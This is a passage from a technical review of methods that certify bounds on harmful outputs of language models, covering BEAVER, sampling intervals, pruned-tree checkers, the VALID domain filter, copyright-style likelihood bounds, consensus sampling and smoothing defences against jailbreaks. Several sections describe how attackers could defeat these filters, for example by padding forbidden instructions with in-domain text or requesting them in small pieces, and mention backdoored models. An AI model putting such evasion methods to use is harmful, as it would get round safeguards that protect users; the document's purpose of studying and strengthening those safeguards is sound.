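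The proof relies on the fact that adding a token never makes a text more probable. If a partial response has a probability above the tolerance $\epsilon$, all its prefixes do too, so the search will reach it. For the same reason, the search expands leaves in decreasing order of probability. It stops when the most probable remaining leaf is at or below $\epsilon$.

The same reasoning limits the computation. A response can begin with only one partial response of a given length, so fewer than $1/\epsilon$ partial responses of each length can have a probability above $\epsilon$. If responses have at most $L$ tokens, the search takes fewer than $L/\epsilon$ forward passes. For 32 tokens and a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.001$, that limit is 32,000.

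Users usually want a small gap or a verdict, and the theorem does not guarantee that this order is the fastest way to either. Suppose token a has probability 0.5 and leads to thousands of equally likely endings, while b has probability 0.4 and always ends the response. BEAVER expands a first, which settles almost none of the probability. Expanding b first would immediately settle 40% of it. In one experiment, a rule that favours branches where it has already found violations certified 73 prompts as safe, compared with 54 for BEAVER's rule, although it used 30% more forward passes.

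With a vocabulary of around 150,000 tokens, keeping every child of every node would take too much memory. BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable next tokens and drops the least probable leaves when the tree gets too large. It counts everything it dropped as if it might pass, so the upper bound stays valid. On the two harder tasks, it dropped about 2% of the probability on average.

### What BEAVER proved about five models

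Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task:

- In the privacy task, the model sees five names with email addresses from the Enron corpus, a collection of the company's internal mail, and has to supply the address for a sixth name. The oracle rejects any response of up to 16 tokens that contains one of 3,294 real Enron addresses.
- In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ file that breaks off just before an insecure line. The oracle applies a fixed list of rules for insecure code to the next 32 tokens.
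- In the toxicity task, the model finishes a provocative sentence in up to 32 tokens. The oracle is a trained classifier called Detoxify.

Every request includes a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that pushes the model to comply. The results therefore apply to models under attack rather than in ordinary use.

A prompt counts as risky if $P_{UB}$ is below 0.9, which proves that the model violates the oracle more than 10% of the time. It counts as safe if $P_{LB}$ is at least 0.9, and as open otherwise. The table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts, in that order.

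| Model | Parameters | Privacy | Code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

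On toxicity, three of the models have at most one prompt certified safe, mainly because most of their responses were toxic by Detoxify's standard, not because the bounds are loose. The upper bound on $P$ averaged 0.24 for Llama-3.3-70B, so at least 76% of its responses were toxic. The figure was at least 68% for Gemma-3-12B and at least 61% for Qwen2.5-14B.

On the code task, by contrast, between 40% and 54% of prompts stayed open, and few were certified safe. Safety is much harder to certify than risk at this threshold because BEAVER has to find accepted responses with a total probability of 0.9 to prove safety, but rejected responses with a total of just over 0.1 to prove risk. It can therefore leave at most 0.1 of the probability unresolved when certifying a prompt as safe, and for Qwen3-4B the unresolved share on code averaged 0.25.

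The searches used about 19 forward passes per prompt on privacy, 1,139 on code and 538 on toxicity. With 32 prompts running at once, a single code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes, and a full set of 300 took less than 25 minutes. On toxicity, the classifier accounted for 73% of that time because BEAVER runs it after every token.

These results apply to sampling at temperature 1 from the model's full distribution. Chatbots often use sharper settings, which concentrate the probability on fewer responses. With a temperature of 0.7 and a choice of at most 20 tokens at each step, BEAVER certified 189 code prompts as safe for Qwen3-4B and left only 9 open. Greedy decoding left none open and took 27 forward passes per prompt, since the search follows only one response to its end. Developers who verify the settings they use therefore get a more relevant answer with less computation.

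BEAVER's bounds are deterministic only for a given set of probabilities. When the researchers repeated the same run, between 3 and 6 of the 300 verdicts changed, because the server returned slightly different probabilities each time. Most prompts are too far from the threshold for this to matter, but the bounds do not account for rounding error.

### Sampling instead of searching

As a baseline, Wadhwa and colleagues used a verifier that draws responses at random. It adds the exact probability of each new response to the accepted or rejected total, so its bounds are as certain as BEAVER's. On toxicity, BEAVER certified prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as the baseline across the five models, and the baseline used 4.4 times as many forward passes. On code, BEAVER certified prompts as risky 1.2 times as often. On privacy, where a few addresses account for most of the probability, the results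 were almost the same, but sampling took 13 times as many passes because it kept drawing the same responses.

The figure of 7.6 depends on requiring certainty. Someone willing to accept a statistical certificate can use a confidence interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, and Nazeri and colleagues apply it to language models. Let $k$ of $n$ independently sampled responses violate the oracle. The interval at confidence $1 - \alpha$ runs from $\underline{p}$ to $\overline{p}$, where

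$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} \underline{p}^{\,j} (1 - \underline{p})^{n-j} = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} \overline{p}^{\,j} (1 - \overline{p})^{n-j} = \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

If the true violation rate were as low as $\underline{p}$, the probability of seeing $k$ or more violations would be only $\alpha/2$. If the rate were at the upper end, the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer would also be $\alpha/2$.

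If 4 out of 10 sampled responses are toxic, the 95% confidence interval for the toxicity rate starts at 12%, above the 10% threshold for calling the prompt risky. If 70% of a model's responses are toxic, a sample of 10 will include at least 4 toxic ones about 99% of the time. Ten responses take at most 320 forward passes, fewer than BEAVER's average of 595 for Gemma-3-12B. Similarly, 36 responses without a violation show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, and they take at most 1,152 passes. At this threshold, ordinary sampling gets similar verdicts to BEAVER's with similar computation, but up to 5% of its intervals may be wrong, which is up to 15 out of 300 prompts on average.

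Sampling runs into trouble when violations are rare. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing $n$ clean responses in a row is $(1-p)^n$. A clean record rules out, at 95% confidence, only those rates for which this chance is below 0.05:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand clean responses therefore show only that the rate is below about 0.3%, even if the true rate is far lower. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million responses. (The two-sided interval above gives a slightly more cautious bound of $3.7/n$.) Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% only multiplies the number of samples by about four.

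The lower end of the interval is zero whenever the sample contains no violation, so a sample that misses a rare violation gives no evidence that it is possible. Nazeri and colleagues address this by searching a partial tree of responses and adding up the probabilities of the violating ones they find. This total is a lower bound on the true rate, regardless of how the search chose where to look. The search can therefore follow an unproved guess about where harmful text lies, since a bad guess makes the bound smaller but still valid.

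One experiment prompted Microsoft's Phi-4 for the ingredients of an explosive and used an oracle that looks for three chemical names. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, sampling found no violations and gave a 95% upper bound of 0.264 on the probability of a violation, which corresponds to about a dozen sampled responses. With the same budget at temperature 1, the tree search gave a lower bound of $2.3 \times 10^{-14}$. It had found that the model named the chemicals after opening with "IAA", an odd, improbable token that was still among the model's top ten. For a similar question to Llama 3.2 3B, the lower bounds at temperature 1 were about $4 \times 10^{-7}$.

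These bounds prove that the violations are possible, but the lower and upper bounds for Phi-4 are 13 orders of magnitude apart. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the results. It estimates rates of around $10^{-4}$ from only 500 responses, but these estimates are not bounds.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with their own implementation of this tree search, using the same budget for both on 50 prompts per task. On toxicity, the tree search certified 20 prompts as risky for Gemma-3-12B, against 47 for BEAVER. It certified none as safe because it counts only violations, not responses that pass. The comparison suits BEAVER, since violations that make up a tenth of all responses are usually easy to find by following the most probable branches. BEAVER would reach a violation with a probability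 of $10^{-14}$ only after every more probable text.

### Trees that discard branches

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, a 2025 paper that treats generation as a Markov chain, introduced a tool called LLMChecker. Like BEAVER, it builds a tree, but it fixes the tree's shape in advance. After each partial response, it keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches $\alpha$ or there are $k$ of them, and the remaining tokens lead to a dead end. Storm, a standard program for analysing Markov chains, then computes the probability that the property holds.

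The trees in the experiments are small, covering between 2 and 10 new tokens. For five tokens from Mistral-7B, the largest tree had about 260,000 states, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours.

LLMChecker's results are exact for the pruned tree, but not for the full model. For example, it reports a probability of 0.0000 that Llama-2-7B continues "Our story" with ten tokens of very readable text. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the tree may have kept as little as $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%, of the probability, and even less wherever the limit of three tokens applied, so the true probability could be almost anything. An upper bound for the model has to include the discarded probability, as BEAVER's does.

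Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, use the same kind of pruned tree to look for harmful text that a model might produce instead of a refusal, and call the method bounded continuation analysis. They gave four models 100 harmful requests, and none produced a harmful response under greedy decoding. They then explored at most two tokens at each step for eight steps, which gives at most 256 beginnings per request, and asked another language model to judge which ones were harmful. The harmful beginnings had a total probability of 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B.

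These numbers are only one-sided bounds. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.99, which would keep at least $0.99^8 = 92\%$ of the probability over eight tokens, but they acknowledge that this guarantee fails wherever two tokens are not enough to reach 99%. So 0.002 does not prove that Llama-3.1-8B is nearly harmless on these requests. The judge also evaluates only the first eight tokens, and a response that starts badly may not stay harmful. The method works better as a measurement. On a subset of the requests, with various jailbreak wordings, Kapoor and colleagues compared its figures with the share of harmful responses among 100 samples per prompt and found rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73.

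### Longer responses

A tree that keeps 99% of the probability at each step is guaranteed to retain only 72% of the total after 32 tokens and 0.7% after 500. To guarantee 90% after 500 tokens, it would have to keep 99.98% at each step, which would require following many more branches.

BEAVER allocates its computation more flexibly, but the number of plausible responses still grows exponentially with length. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures how many next tokens a model effectively chooses between. If this branching factor is $B$, there are about $B^N$ plausible responses of $N$ tokens, each with a probability of around $1/B^N$. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on science and maths questions, $B$ was 1.28, so there was little choice at most steps. That still gives about 2,700 plausible responses of 32 tokens and more than $10^{53}$ of 500 tokens.

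At this branching factor, the probability of a typical response drops below a tolerance of 0.001 after 28 tokens. A tolerance ten times smaller adds only about nine tokens. These figures are a rough guide, because they come from different prompts and a sharper sampling setting than BEAVER's experiments, but they may help explain why BEAVER left so much unresolved at 32 tokens.

Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor often falls as a response goes on. The average of 1.28 already includes that decline. For reasoning models, which write long answers, the average was 1.23. That still gives about $10^{45}$ plausible responses of 500 tokens. The number of plausible responses stops growing with length only if the model becomes almost certain of every further token.

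Wadhwa and colleagues measured how a finer tolerance changes the average unresolved share and number of forward passes per prompt for Qwen3-4B.

| Tolerance | Code: unresolved share | Passes | Open prompts | Toxicity: unresolved share | Passes | Open prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.393 | 219 | 176 | 0.268 | 82 | 118 |
| 0.001 | 0.247 | 1,161 | 143 | 0.224 | 561 | 103 |
| 0.0001 | 0.153 | 6,126 | 99 | 0.178 | 4,068 | 95 |

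On code, each tenfold step takes about five times as many passes and removes a bit more than a third of the unresolved share. If that pattern continued, reducing the share to 0.01 would take about 80 million passes per prompt for 32-token responses.

BEAVER spends much of this effort separating responses that get the same verdict from the oracle. A refusal can have thousands of wordings, and each is a separate leaf. The clearest example is an experiment with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. BEAVER cannot search over the chains, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of 10 prompts per task and searched over the first 32 tokens of the answer that followed each chain. On toxicity, 301 of the chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking ended in a decision to refuse. BEAVER certified 9 of the answers that followed as risky and only one as safe. It left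 the other 291 undecided, mostly because the refusals had so many possible phrasings.

The same model drafted 164 pieces of code in its chains that passed the oracle, and for 80 of them BEAVER certified the answer as risky. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft broke off before the insecure line, which the model then wrote in its answer. This is a simpler explanation than the model planning one thing and writing another.

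Longer responses can hinder proofs of risk less than proofs of safety. If a violation comes early and no later text can undo it, BEAVER can reject the whole branch after a few tokens, and it needs to reject only a tenth of the probability to prove risk. To prove safety, it has to follow nine tenths of the probability to the end of the response, unless the oracle can also accept a response early.

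### More than one prompt

Each of BEAVER's certificates holds for one exact prompt. To generalize, Wadhwa and colleagues treat their 300 prompts per task as a random sample from a larger collection and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of that collection that BEAVER would certify as risky. With 95% confidence, that share is at least 42% on privacy and 27% on code for every model. On toxicity, the lower limit ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B.

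Open prompts count as not risky, so only the lower ends of these intervals can be used as bounds on the true share of risky prompts. The interval for Qwen3-4B on toxicity is 14% to 23%, but 104 of the 300 sampled prompts were open. If all of them were risky, the share in the sample would be 53%. The collections are also narrow. Each contains between 4,096 and 10,000 prompts, made by combining at most 50 requests per task with system prompts that a program assembled from stock sentences. At BEAVER's average speed, checking every prompt in a collection would take about six hours or less and would replace the confidence interval with a count.

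Checking prompts one at a time soon becomes impossible as the set grows. A 20-word question with five options per word has 95 trillion versions, and checking them all at the speed of the code task would take about 14 million years. BEAVER uses the splitting and bookkeeping of image verification, but it has no equivalent of a bound that covers a whole box of inputs, because each forward pass processes one exact text.

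In principle, BEAVER's search could be extended to a set $X$ of prompts by using methods for bounding attention to compute a lower bound on each response's probability that holds for every prompt in $X$. But errors in these bounds that do no harm in a chain of greedy proofs would multiply from token to token here. If the bounds allow each next-token probability to be 10% lower than it is for the original prompt, the search can count a 32-token response at only $0.9^{32}$, or 3.4%, of its original probability. Even if the search had judged every response to the original prompt, the interval it could prove for all of $X$ would then cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

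## VALID: a probability bound that holds for every prompt

Bounds on a network's output probabilities over a whole set of prompts get looser with every token. Emde and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the large model behind a filter instead of bounding it directly. In their method, VALID, the filter's rule limits how probable any given response can be. The limit holds for every prompt of any length, including jailbreaks nobody has invented yet, whereas each bound that Wadhwa and colleagues compute holds for one prompt. The certificate covers only the filtered system, not the large model on its own.

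### The filter and its proof

The intended use is a chatbot with a narrow job, such as answering health questions. The deployer needs two models. The large model $L$ is an ordinary, capable language model. The guide $G$ is a small language model trained only on permitted text, and it assigns each response $y$ a probability $G(y)$ without reading the prompt. For a prompt $x$, the system works as follows:

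1. $L$ samples a response $y$ with $N$ tokens.
2. The filter returns $y$ if

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN.$$

3. Otherwise $L$ tries again, up to $T$ attempts in all. If no response passes, the system abstains.

The number $k$ is an allowance in bits per token, where each bit is a factor of two. With $k = 5$, the large model's probability may be up to 32 times the guide's for each token.

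Let $M(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the filtered system returns $y$. If $y$ fails the test for prompt $x$, the system never returns it, and $M(y \mid x) = 0$. If $y$ passes, the test itself guarantees that $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$. Each attempt produces $y$ with probability at most $L(y \mid x)$, and there are at most $T$ attempts, so in both cases

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

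The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side because the guide does not take it as input. An attacker can still change $L(y \mid x)$, but raising it too far makes $y$ fail the test, so the attacker has to keep a response's probability low to get it through the filter. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the response "The cow drinks milk". A prompt to repeat this sentence makes it very probable, so the filter may reject it. A vaguer question about which animal drinks milk makes it less probable, so it may pass.

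The proof holds regardless of how $L$ was trained or whether someone has jailbroken it, but it requires the filter to use the probability with which $L$ actually sampled the response. The bound weakens if the server rounds differently when sampling than when computing the probability for the filter.

Suppose $k = 5$, $T = 1$, and the guide gives a forbidden response an average probability of $2^{-9}$ per token. With 5 tokens, the bound is $2^{25} \cdot 2^{-45} = 2^{-20}$, about one in a million. With 50 tokens, it is $2^{250} \cdot 2^{-450} = 2^{-200}$. The bound shrinks with length whenever the guide's probability per token is below $2^{-k}$.

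The allowance grows with length because the difference between the two models also grows with length. In one of the paper's examples, the large model gives every token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 to each token of a permitted response and 0.01 to each token of a forbidden one. The log ratio is 1 bit per token for permitted text and 3.3 bits per token for forbidden text. A fixed allowance of 20 bits would reject permitted responses longer than 20 tokens and accept forbidden ones of up to 6 tokens. An allowance of 2 bits per token accepts the permitted responses and rejects the forbidden ones at every length.

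### From one response to all forbidden ones

A user who asks for help with tax fraud rarely cares about the exact wording. The probability that matters is the total over all forbidden responses. Let $F_N$ be the set of those with $N$ tokens. Adding up the individual bounds gives

$$M(F_N \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(F_N),$$

where $G(F_N)$ is the probability that the guide writes any of them. At $N = 50$, $k = 5$ and $T = 1$, the right-hand side is below 1 only if $G(F_N)$ is below $2^{-250}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-76}$. No amount of sampling from the guide could confirm a number that small.

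In the worked example, every forbidden response of 50 tokens has a guide probability of $2^{-450}$. Their total probability stays below $2^{-250}$ only if there are fewer than $2^{200}$ of them, or 16 choices per token. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $2^{848}$ sequences of that length. Most are gibberish, but the forbidden ones include every sensible response on every unwanted subject, in every wording.

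Since nobody can compute this sum, the domain certificate uses only the largest individual bound in a finite test set. Emde and colleagues recommend certifying at about $10^{-9}$ for an example deployer who handles 10 requests per second and tolerates one response from the test set per year. This limit is low enough for any one response, since the deployer handles about 315 million requests a year. But if the test set contains 1,000 responses, each just within the limit, the certificate allows up to 315 of them per year.

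For a finite test set, a deployer could add up the bounds to get a valid limit on the probability of producing any of those exact strings. The limit would not cover a forbidden text with one comma changed, because that string is outside the test set.

Greedy decoding removes the difficulty. If the filter counts the greedy response as having probability 1, then $M(y \mid x)$ is either 0 or 1 for every response, so any response with a bound below 1 has probability 0. A set of such responses also has total probability 0, as it would under a grammar constraint. However, every response the system returns must have an average guide probability of at least $2^{-k}$ per token, which could exclude many good answers.

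### Three test domains

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions.

| Permitted domain | Large model | Guide | Out-of-domain test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 34 million | film reviews, an old Bible and other text |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 109 million | posts on other subjects, plus the texts above |
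| Medical questions | Llama 3, 8 billion | 184 million | answers to non-medical questions |

When $k$ was set so that the filter rejected 10% of permitted test responses, 95% of out-of-domain responses in each domain had a bound below $10^{-10}$. The other 5% may have weaker bounds, and the domain certificate depends on the weakest bound. For medical questions, a domain certificate of $10^{-5}$ required rejecting about 15% of permitted responses.

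For computer science news, the maximum that Emde and colleagues report is the 99.99th percentile. They used the percentile because some test texts just repeated phrases such as "Nanaimo British Columbia", to which both models gave high probabilities. Excluding meaningless text is reasonable, but a percentile cutoff would also exclude any harmful text in the top 0.01%.

They also compared each bound with the large model's probability for the same response to an ordinary prompt. For medical questions, with 10% of permitted responses rejected, the median bound was about $10^{24}$ times smaller, and 99% of bounds were at least a million times smaller. For off-topic responses that Llama had written, the median bound was $10^{33}$ times smaller than Llama's probability. But for a tenth of these responses the bound was at least $10^8$ times larger, so the certificate does not guarantee that they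 are any less likely than they were from the unfiltered model on an ordinary prompt.

Allowing more attempts reduces refusals. Five attempts roughly halved the share of permitted responses rejected for $k$ above 2, and even ten attempts make the bound only ten times larger. More attempts help little when the large model samples at a low temperature, because it keeps proposing nearly the same text.

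Emde and colleagues used PubMedQA, a set of research questions answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", to measure how much the certificate reduces usefulness. Llama alone scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% with a certificate of $10^{-5}$ and to 47.7% with one of $10^{-10}$. A question counts as correct only if Llama chooses the right answer and the filter accepts the long written answer supplied with the dataset, so the scores do not test explanations written by the system itself.

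The results were much worse on medical and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam. The score was 37.1% with a certificate of 1, which excludes nothing, and 14.1% with one of $10^{-10}$. These figures correct an error in an earlier version of the paper. The guide was trained on PubMedQA, and Emde and colleagues attribute the drop to the different style of the exam questions. A guide can evidently reject good medical answers because their phrasing is unfamiliar.

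Deploying the guide alone would remove the need for the filter, but small specialised models perform worse. On a toy task of sorting characters, a small model trained only on that task produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model.

### Context, copied text and opposite meanings

A guide that doesn't take the prompt as input also can't be used to check whether a response fits it. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. The filter may accept this answer because it would be a good one to a question about tax returns. They suggest training the large model to repeat the subject in its answer, so that the word "shower" would show that the response is off topic. This would help with honest mistakes, but an attacker can ask for a short answer that leaves out the subject.

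The guide may also fail to separate similar sentences with opposite meanings. "Take this drug with alcohol" and "Never take this drug with alcohol" are both medical text, and a small model may assign them similar probabilities. Emde and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that VALID can stop a model from discussing unwanted subjects but probably cannot align it. A certificate for the medical domain therefore gives little protection against bad medical advice.

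Their third concern is an attacker who tells the model to copy a string to which the guide assigns high probability and then to explain how to build a bomb. They reply that the attacker sees only whether the system answered, not the guide's probabilities, and that a guide with no training on bombs is very unlikely to produce useful instructions.

That reply understates the risk, because the allowance covers the response as a whole. Suppose $k = 5$ and an attacker asks for 200 tokens of ordinary medical text followed by 50 tokens of bomb instructions. The large model gives each token a probability of $1/2$. The guide gives $2^{-3}$ to each medical token and $2^{-15}$ to each token of the instructions. The instructions alone would have a log ratio of $50 \times 14 = 700$ bits, against an allowance of 250, so the filter would reject them. But the medical text adds 400 bits to the log ratio and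 1,000 to the allowance, so the full response passes with a log ratio of 1,100 bits against an allowance of 1,250.

The certificate still holds in this example because each exact response has a probability of $2^{-250}$, well below its bound of $2^{-100}$. But there can be $2^{250}$ such responses, with different medical openings and different wordings of the instructions, so the attacker can get the instructions nearly every time. Testing each passage separately would stop this attack, though it would probably reject more good answers.

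### The origin in copyright

VALID adapts an idea from Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, who wanted to limit how often a model reproduces a copyrighted work from its training data. For each work $C$, they compare the model $p$ with a safe model trained without access to $C$. The model is $k$-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt and every response,

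$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^k \cdot \text{safe}_C(y \mid x).$$

Here $k$ is a total number of bits for the whole response, so summing over a set of responses adds no factor for length. If $V_C$ is the set of all outputs substantially similar to $C$, then

$$p(V_C \mid x) \le 2^k \cdot \text{safe}_C(V_C \mid x).$$

If $k = 10$ and a safe model reproduces $C$ by accident once in a billion responses, the bounded model does so at most about once in a million. At $k = 5$ per token, VALID allows 250 bits for a 50-token response, so its set-level bound becomes vacuous.

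Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical, so Vyas and colleagues split the data in half and train one model on each half. If a work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for it.

The safe model reads the prompt, so if the prompt contains the copyrighted text and asks for it to be printed, the safe model will print it, and the guarantee allows the main model to do the same. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a word processor does not infringe copyright when it pastes a copyrighted text. For a chatbot that must stay on topic, the same exception would let users obtain forbidden text by including it in the prompt, so Emde and colleagues hide the prompt from the guide.

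They also limit the number of attempts. One of the copyright algorithms keeps sampling until a response passes, so the probability of each accepted response is its original probability divided by the chance of acceptance. If only one sampled response in a million passes for some prompt, each accepted response becomes a million times as likely as it was originally. With at most $T$ attempts, its probability increases by at most a factor of $T$ for any prompt.

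In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) constructs a training method for which another algorithm by Vyas and colleagues returns a training text word for word, with probability 1, when the prompt describes only the text's ideas. The algorithm still satisfies its stated bound, because the bound varies with the prompt and is meaningless for this one.

Even a fixed $k$ for every prompt does not protect against repeated queries. Cohen constructs models that satisfy near access-freeness for any $k$ above zero, relative to a safe model that outputs pure noise, yet let a user recover the entire training set. For small $k$, each answer is a single bit slightly biased towards a bit of the training data, so a user can recover that bit by repeating the query enough times.

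VALID is open to a similar strategy. In the worked example, the bound for a 50-token response is $2^{-200}$, too small for anyone to obtain the response in one piece. But an attacker could ask for it in ten pieces of five tokens, each with a bound of $2^{-20}$. If the attacker can recognise each piece when it appears, the certificates guarantee only that obtaining all ten takes at least about ten million queries on average. With single-token pieces, that number falls to 800.

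### Later likelihood-ratio bounds

*Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (2026) keeps VALID's filter but replaces the guide with a pretrained language model, fine-tuned to separate acceptable text from text the system should refuse. Two versions of the method, called PRISM, rejected out-of-domain text better and gave tighter bounds across eight data settings. The proof still holds because it does not depend on how the guide was trained. But pretraining exposes the guide to many forbidden subjects, so there is less reason to expect it to assign low probabilities to forbidden texts outside the test set.

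Other successors follow the copyright work and bound whole sets of outputs. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several models, of which at least $s$ are safe, without knowing which ones. In each round, a randomly chosen model proposes a response, and every model computes its probability. The system accepts the response with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{average of all the probabilities}}$$

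and abstains after $R$ failed rounds. A response that only one model finds likely rarely passes. For every prompt and every set of unsafe outputs, the probability of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models. If that average is one in a million and $R = 100$, the combined system produces an unsafe output at most once in 10,000 responses.

The bound needs no definition of harm and has no factor for response length. But all the models read the prompt, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a jailbreak that works on most of them defeats the method. They expect the method to be more useful against a backdoor planted in one model. The system can also abstain often, because even harmless language models may rarely agree on the probability of a whole response. If each round has a 1% chance of success, the system abstains on 37% of requests after 100 rounds. *Towards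 Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by tracking failed rounds and excluding models that appear unsafe for a task.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies the limit during generation. At each token, the system mixes the predictions of a large model and a safe one trained on openly licensed text, staying as close to the large model as a budget allows. Unused budget carries over to later tokens, and the budgets add up to a limit $K$ on the whole response. The paper tests the method with Llama 3.1 70B and a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model. Among settings that removed at least 75% of the measured excess copying, the best factuality score was 0.53 and the best fluency score was 4.02 out of 5, compared with 0.09 and 3.0 for the safe model alone. Generation was about 1.1 times slower.

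The main version limits the average log ratio between the combined model and the safe one, which is a weaker guarantee than limiting it for every response. An average limit of 20 bits would, by itself, let a passage with a probability of $2^{-450}$ under the safe model appear about 4.5% of the time, though the limits at each token are stricter than that. He et al. also give a worst-case version, which would give the same passage a probability of at most $2^{-430}$, but the total limit again grows with length. Their smallest setting, 0.1 per token for up to 200 tokens, gives $K = 20$, which allows an unwanted output to be at least a million times as likely as under the safe model.

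*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data on how often a safe model breaks a rule to cap the ratio between the new model and the safe one, so that the expected rate of violations stays below a chosen level. The user doesn't have to guess a suitable $k$, but the guarantee is an average over prompts like those in the data. If 1% of prompts contain a certain phrase and a model fails on exactly those prompts, it meets a 1% limit, but an attacker who knows the phrase can make it fail every time.

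## Certificates from smoothing, voting and sampled prompts

Unlike the proof behind VALID, which uses the probabilities that the large model assigns to its responses, the methods in this section need only the model's answers. They certify a system built around the model, such as a majority vote over its answers to many altered copies of a prompt, so the model's size doesn't matter and researchers can apply them to closed models such as GPT-4o. However, most of these proofs have to assume the worst-case model that could have given the observed answers.

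### Deleting tokens and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier with a vote over randomly altered copies of its input. For text, the simplest alteration is deletion. Suppose a classifier labels a 20-token prompt "harmful" or "harmless". The smoothed version keeps 5 tokens at random, deletes the other 15 and labels what is left. The final label is the most common one over all choices of 5 tokens.

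Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ of the tokens. A copy that keeps none of the replaced tokens is identical for the original prompt and the attacked one, so it gets the same label. With $n$ tokens and $s$ of them kept, the share of such copies is

$$\rho = \binom{n-r}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}.$$

The attack can change the label only on the remaining share, $1 - \rho$. In the worst case, all of those copies voted for the winner before the attack and vote for the runner-up after it. If the original vote shares are $p_A$ and $p_B$, the winner's share falls by at most $1 - \rho$ and the runner-up's rises by at most $1 - \rho$. The label therefore stays the same if

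$$p_A - p_B > 2(1 - \rho).$$

With only two labels, this means $p_A > 1.5 - \rho$.

| Replaced tokens | Copies that miss all of them | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | above 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.55 | above 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.40 | above 1.10, so impossible |

There are 15,504 ways to keep 5 tokens out of 20, so a program can try them all and compute the shares exactly. For longer prompts, it has to sample copies and use a confidence limit for $p_A$, so the certificate is statistical.

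Keeping fewer tokens makes it possible to certify against larger attacks. When 2 of 20 tokens are kept, a vote share above 0.95 is enough to certify against five replacements. But two tokens are rarely enough to tell what the user is asking, so the classifier is unlikely to reach that share.

### A condition that is too weak

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this kind of vote against jailbreaks in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their system blocks attention to the dropped tokens instead of deleting them, so the remaining tokens keep their positions. It never drops the system prompt or the chat template. They also fine-tune Llama 3 8B on prompts with gaps so that it handles missing text better.

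The paper prints the certificate as $p_A - p_B > 1 - 2\rho$, but its proof ends with a threshold of $2(1 - \rho)$, which is larger by 1. In the 20-token example, the printed condition certifies any majority against one replaced token. But a 60% majority is not safe, because one replacement can lower it by 25 percentage points to 35%.

Under the condition that the proof supports, certifying even one replacement requires dropping more than half of the tokens. Cheng and colleagues report an average certified radius (here, the number of tokens an attacker may replace) of 14.6 when the system keeps 70% of the tokens, but the correct radius is zero. When the system keeps 30%, they report an average of 22.5, but the condition allows at most one replacement. The misprint can't fully explain these discrepancies, because with the paper's 100,000 sampled copies, even the printed condition allows at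 most seven replacements when the system keeps 70%.

The measured attack results don't depend on this algebra. When 70% of the tokens were kept, the success rate of GCG, a program that searches for jailbreak suffixes, fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. That is evidence about GCG, and a different attack could succeed more often.

### Assuming that most edits do little

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, start from the standard condition but multiply its right-hand side by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

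$$p_A - p_B > 2\gamma(1 - \rho).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the probability that the label changes when a copy contains an edited word. If $\gamma$ were 0.5 in the 20-token example, the vote share needed to certify one edit would drop from 0.75 to 0.63, and a vote share of 0.80 would then be enough to certify three edits.

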